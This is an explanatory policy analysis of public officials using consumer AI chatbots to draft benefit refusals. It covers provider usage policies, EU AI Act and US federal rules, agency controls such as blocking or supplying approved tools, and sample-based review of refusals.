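OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all apply rules on high-stakes decisions to individual users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Essential government services are one of these areas. The rule in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) covered "high-stakes decisions". The new wording also covers submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights or access to services.

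Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) similarly prohibits automated decisions made "without human supervision" that seriously harm people's rights, for example in social welfare.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more demanding. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The policy applies to recommendations on who is eligible for government benefits and how much they receive. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" each recommendation and have the authority to change it. The claimant must also be told that AI was involved. Where the law permits, Anthropic waives the review for decisions wholly in the claimant's favour, but not for refusals.

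| | Must a person review the decision? | Must the claimant be told about the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Not in this rule |
| Google | Yes, described as supervision | Not in this rule |
| Anthropic | Yes, someone qualified | Yes |

An officer who reads and signs the letter probably satisfies OpenAI's and Google's policies, since neither specifies how thorough the review must be. Anthropic's requirements depend on what the chatbot did. Its policy exempts internal drafting and analysis that is not the final recommendation, and help carrying out a decision a person has already made. An officer who had already decided to refuse the claim therefore wouldn't have to mention Claude. But if Claude had chosen the grounds for refusal, sending the letter without telling the claimant would probably break Anthropic's policy.

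Pasting the file may also violate the chatbot provider's rules. Anthropic prohibits breaches of privacy law, such as sharing personal information without consent, and Google has a similar rule.

The rules for police work are stricter. OpenAI prohibits use for law enforcement without its approval, so an immigration agent who asked ChatGPT to write a use-of-force report would now probably need permission from both the company and the agency. Anthropic bans using its models to make or suggest criminal justice decisions, even if a person reviews them.

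### Whether a provider could tell

As with the child protection report, a provider's software could probably identify a benefits file but not confirm that the user was an official. The request to write a refusal also suggests an official, but a trainer or a claimant's adviser might make the same request.

Even if the provider knew that the user was an official, it would have to ask the user whether they had followed the rules on review and disclosure. The chat looks the same whether the official then checks every fact against the file or signs the letter unread, and the provider never sees the letter that the claimant receives.

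The companies monitor their services. Anthropic may warn users or limit, suspend or end their access, and OpenAI also describes monitoring and penalties. Google combines automated systems with human review, according to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. The page lists fraud, privacy violations and attempts to get around safety protections as examples of what Google looks for. It doesn't list high-stakes decisions, but Google may look for misuse beyond these examples.

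If Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product or by email. None of the three companies' rules on high-stakes decisions provides for notifying the user's employer or the person whose case is being decided. A warning might change what the officer does next time, but it would not reverse the claimant's refusal.

### What the contract would have added

Massachusetts provides ChatGPT to state employees under its own contract. According to the state's *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees*, the assistant runs in a "walled-off environment", and OpenAI does not use prompts to train its public models. The system logs basic activity for security, audit and compliance, but officials review the logs only if needed and through formal procedures. ChatGPT's memory feature may keep some details from earlier chats, such as the user's role.

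None of these terms applies to the benefits officer's free account. The consumer terms the officer accepted determine how long the provider keeps the chat and whether it may train on the text. The officer may be able to turn training off, but the agency cannot check the setting, and the file has already left the agency's systems.

Paying for an account does not solve this. Forrester notes that subscriptions costing $20 or $30 a month fall well below the spending levels at which some US states review a purchase. A team could therefore officially buy a chatbot subscription without anyone at the agency reading the terms.

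A contract can also help an agency investigate a mistake. After the New South Wales upload, the Reconstruction Authority had to rely on the contractor for a copy of the spreadsheet. If the contractor had used an agency account, an administrator might have retrieved it directly, depending on the contract and the settings.

However, these terms mainly protect the claimant's data. Keeping logs won't prevent an official from wrongly refusing a claim if nobody reads them. A contract can even relax the provider's rules, because Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it considers their safeguards adequate.

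### What the agency's own controls would catch

The Dutch municipality of Meierijstad runs its own version of GovChat-NL, an open-source chatbot platform for public bodies. The municipality carried out a data protection impact assessment and requires staff to complete AI training before getting access, according to the Algorithm Register's *GovChat-NL/GAIMS* (2026). Only the user and the application's administrator can see the chat history. Staff remain responsible for judging and applying the answers.

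If the benefits officer worked there but used free ChatGPT, the assessment would cover a different tool and the administrator could not look up the chat. The training might still help, because an officer who has learned that chatbots invent rules may check the letter more carefully.

Controls on refusals would still apply. A second officer who has to approve every refusal will see this one too, but probably won't know that a chatbot wrote it. In Victoria, the team manager approved the child protection report despite its contradictory account of the doll. A reviewer who reads only the letter may also miss an error that would be obvious from the file.

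The agency would keep a copy of the letter as usual, but would have the prompt only if the officer saved it. It couldn't tell the claimant about a chatbot it didn't know the officer had used. The claimant would keep any right of appeal, which may be their best protection, but it helps only people who use it. If 20 of 100 wrongly refused claimants appeal and 16 win, 84 still don't get the benefit.

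### Who is responsible under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "providers" and "deployers". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is part of a personal, non-professional activity. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. OpenAI is a provider, but an agency can be one too.

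It is unclear whether an agency counts as the deployer under the AI Act when an officer uses a chatbot without approval. AI Act Register Pilot's *Deployer obligations* (2026) argues that it does, because professional use by even one employee binds the organisation. The company that published it sells software for detecting such use. The best argument for this reading is that an agency could otherwise avoid its duties by never approving any chatbot. A refusal that the officer drafts with the chatbot also goes out in the agency's name.

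An agency that has banned and blocked chatbots has arguably not allowed any use "under its authority". It also cannot supervise a tool it does not know about. The officer might then be the deployer, since refusing someone a benefit is not a personal activity. No court or regulator appears to have settled who the deployer is. The case for treating the agency as the deployer is strongest where managers knew about the chatbot and could have stopped its use.

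### When a general chatbot becomes high-risk

The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities are meant to use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits. The classification depends on the purpose the provider intended, which is hard to determine for a chatbot with so many uses.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a chatbot as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones. Excluding such uses in the terms would not be enough if the company's marketing promotes them. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow their chatbots to help with benefits decisions if a person reviews the result. By the draft's reasoning, that could make ChatGPT and Claude high-risk systems and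 leave the companies with the provider's duties.

Those duties can also pass to the agency. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. Schram, van Zutphen and van Beek (2024) warn in *Uitvoeringsanalyse Digital Decade AI-verordening*, an analysis for the association of Dutch municipalities, that this could happen to a municipality that uses ChatGPT or Copilot to decide on access to benefits. The municipality would then need to put a CE marking on the system to declare that it meets EU requirements, which would be difficult because the municipality neither built nor controls the model.

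Schram and colleagues are considering a municipality that uses a chatbot this way. It is less clear that one officer changes a system's purpose by pasting in one file. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

Under the draft, for example, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about an individual's claim would be high-risk, even if the case handler makes the final decision. The European Commission would exempt from the high-risk category a tool that summarises medical reports, if the case handler must also review the relevant information in the reports. It would also exempt a writing assistant that polishes a manager's completed evaluation without adding content.

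In the case of the refusal letter, the chatbot resembles the writing assistant if the officer had already decided, except that it produces new text, but it is closer to the legal chatbot if the chatbot chose the grounds. The exemption for summaries is broad, and a summary that omits a claimant's disability could lead to a wrong refusal even if the case handler was supposed to check the original.

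These guidelines are not binding. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for standalone systems, such as those used for benefits. The Commission's draft mentions a later deadline of 2 August 2030 for some older systems intended for public authorities.

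Once the duties apply, deployers of a high-risk system must assign competent people with real authority to oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, according to the law firm Freshfields. AI Act Register Pilot also lists a duty to tell people when such a system helps make a decision about them. Public bodies must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

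The claimant in the benefits officer's case has none of these protections yet. The AI Act already requires employers to promote staff knowledge of AI, but the 2026 changes softened this duty. Employers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, and now they have to take measures that support its development. Data protection law applies to the claimant's file whichever chatbot the officer uses.

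Even after December 2027, the agency has to keep only the logs it controls, which probably don't include the history of a private account. So the agency could be legally responsible for a decision without having the record of how the officer reached it.

### US rules and official inventories

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. Its 2024 policy required most agencies to list their uses of AI every year, according to a news report on Nordot. If an agency used AI to detect benefits fraud, for example, a person had to review the results, and anyone harmed could seek a remedy.

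Memorandum M-25-21 replaced that policy in April 2025. It kept the annual inventories and required safeguards for "high-impact" AI, such as impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. A chatbot that chose the grounds for a refusal could meet that test, but one that only worded the officer's decision probably would not. The memorandum applies to federal agencies, not directly to the state and county staff who decide many benefit claims.

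The inventories list the purposes for which an agency uses AI, called use cases, but do not count individual staff accounts. An agency could enter "drafting letters with a chatbot" once however many employees did it, and it cannot list a personal account it doesn't know about.

New Zealand's 2026 survey shows what such an inventory counts. The Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* reports 545 use cases from 59 public organisations. The previous survey found 272 in 70 organisations. Only 167 of the 545 were in operation, so most were at an earlier stage, such as planning or design.

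The published results do not include the number of staff or tasks involved. The official total doubled, which is evidence of more AI projects but does not show whether unsanctioned use rose or fell. Agencies could use an anonymous survey to estimate how many staff use unsanctioned chatbots, and add that estimate to each inventory.

### Blocking consumer chatbots

The argument for blocking is that it does not depend on the officer following a rule. British guidance from 2024 told civil servants never to enter personal data into public AI tools, yet interviewees in *Fault Lines* described council staff entering personal data from case notes. The guidance was for central government, so the comparison is imperfect. The Victorian regulator ordered blocking because it did not trust guidance alone.

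The main objection to blocking chatbots on office computers is that an officer can still use them on a private phone. Forrester warns that blocking leads staff to use chatbots where their employer cannot see it. It bases this warning on experience with other unapproved software, not on measurements of what staff do after an agency blocks chatbots.

A block probably prevents more large uploads than small ones. Moving a 12,000-row spreadsheet to a phone takes some effort, and many people would give up, but photographing one claimant's letter takes seconds. That single letter may be enough for a chatbot to draft a refusal.

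### Supplying approved ones

Massachusetts and Meierijstad offer staff an approved chatbot, and Everett moved its staff towards Microsoft's Copilot. The best evidence for this approach is that the share of AI users with personal accounts fell in Netskope's data, although the number of people using such accounts probably rose.

Williams writes in *Shadow AI is a security problem* that 85 percent of employees keep putting company data into unapproved tools even when approved ones are available. The 85 percent presumably refers only to employees who already did this regularly, since they made up only about half of employees at larger companies. Williams runs the security company that did the research.

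A more serious objection is that approving a chatbot does not ensure that anyone checks its answers. If the benefits officer had used Meierijstad's chatbot, the claimant's data would have been better protected, but the letter could have been just as wrong. Both Massachusetts and Meierijstad leave the checking to the user. The Australian welfare review contained invented references even though the consultants had used the department's own licensed system. The controls on the CISA director's permission did not prevent the sensitive uploads.

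Meierijstad's system does not always keep a full record either, because users can choose a temporary chat, which it does not store. An officer could draft a refusal that way, and the agency would have no more record of the prompt than if the officer had used a free account.

Approving a chatbot may increase the number of errors by making its use more common. Suppose an agency issues 10,000 refusals a year, chatbots draft 5 percent of them, and officers miss a serious chatbot error in 2 percent of those drafts. That makes 10 faulty refusals. If an approved tool raises the share of chatbot drafts to 50 percent and officers check no better, there will be 100. A fair comparison would subtract the errors officers would have made writing those letters themselves, which could be more or fewer.

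### Building protections into the model

A protection built into the model covers even officials whom no agency contract or block covers. EU lawmakers recently relied on this kind of protection for a different harm. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For systems not designed to make such images, the ban depends partly on whether the provider has taken adequate precautions. The EU's list of possible precautions includes training models to refuse, filtering content and detecting abuse.

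Doing the same for benefits decisions would be harder. Software can often recognise a sexual image from the image itself, but a correct refusal of benefits and a wrong one may read almost identically. A model would need the whole file and the current rules to tell them apart. If the protection applied only to officials, the provider would also have to infer users' jobs from their chats, which raises the privacy problem discussed earlier.

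A modest version could avoid that problem. Whenever anyone asked for a letter refusing a benefit, the chatbot could list the facts and rules the letter relies on and ask the user to check them. This might help a careful officer, but a hurried one could ignore the request, and one who found it annoying could switch to another chatbot.

An agency can protect claimants without knowing which chatbot, if any, its officers use. Each month, a second officer could decide a random sample of refused cases from the file before seeing the refusal letter. If 2 percent of refusals were wrong, a sample of 50 would have about a 64 percent chance of including at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and repeating the check would soon reveal a pattern. The check would find errors by people as well as by chatbots, but it would not undo the disclosure of a file that an officer had already pasted into a personal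 account.
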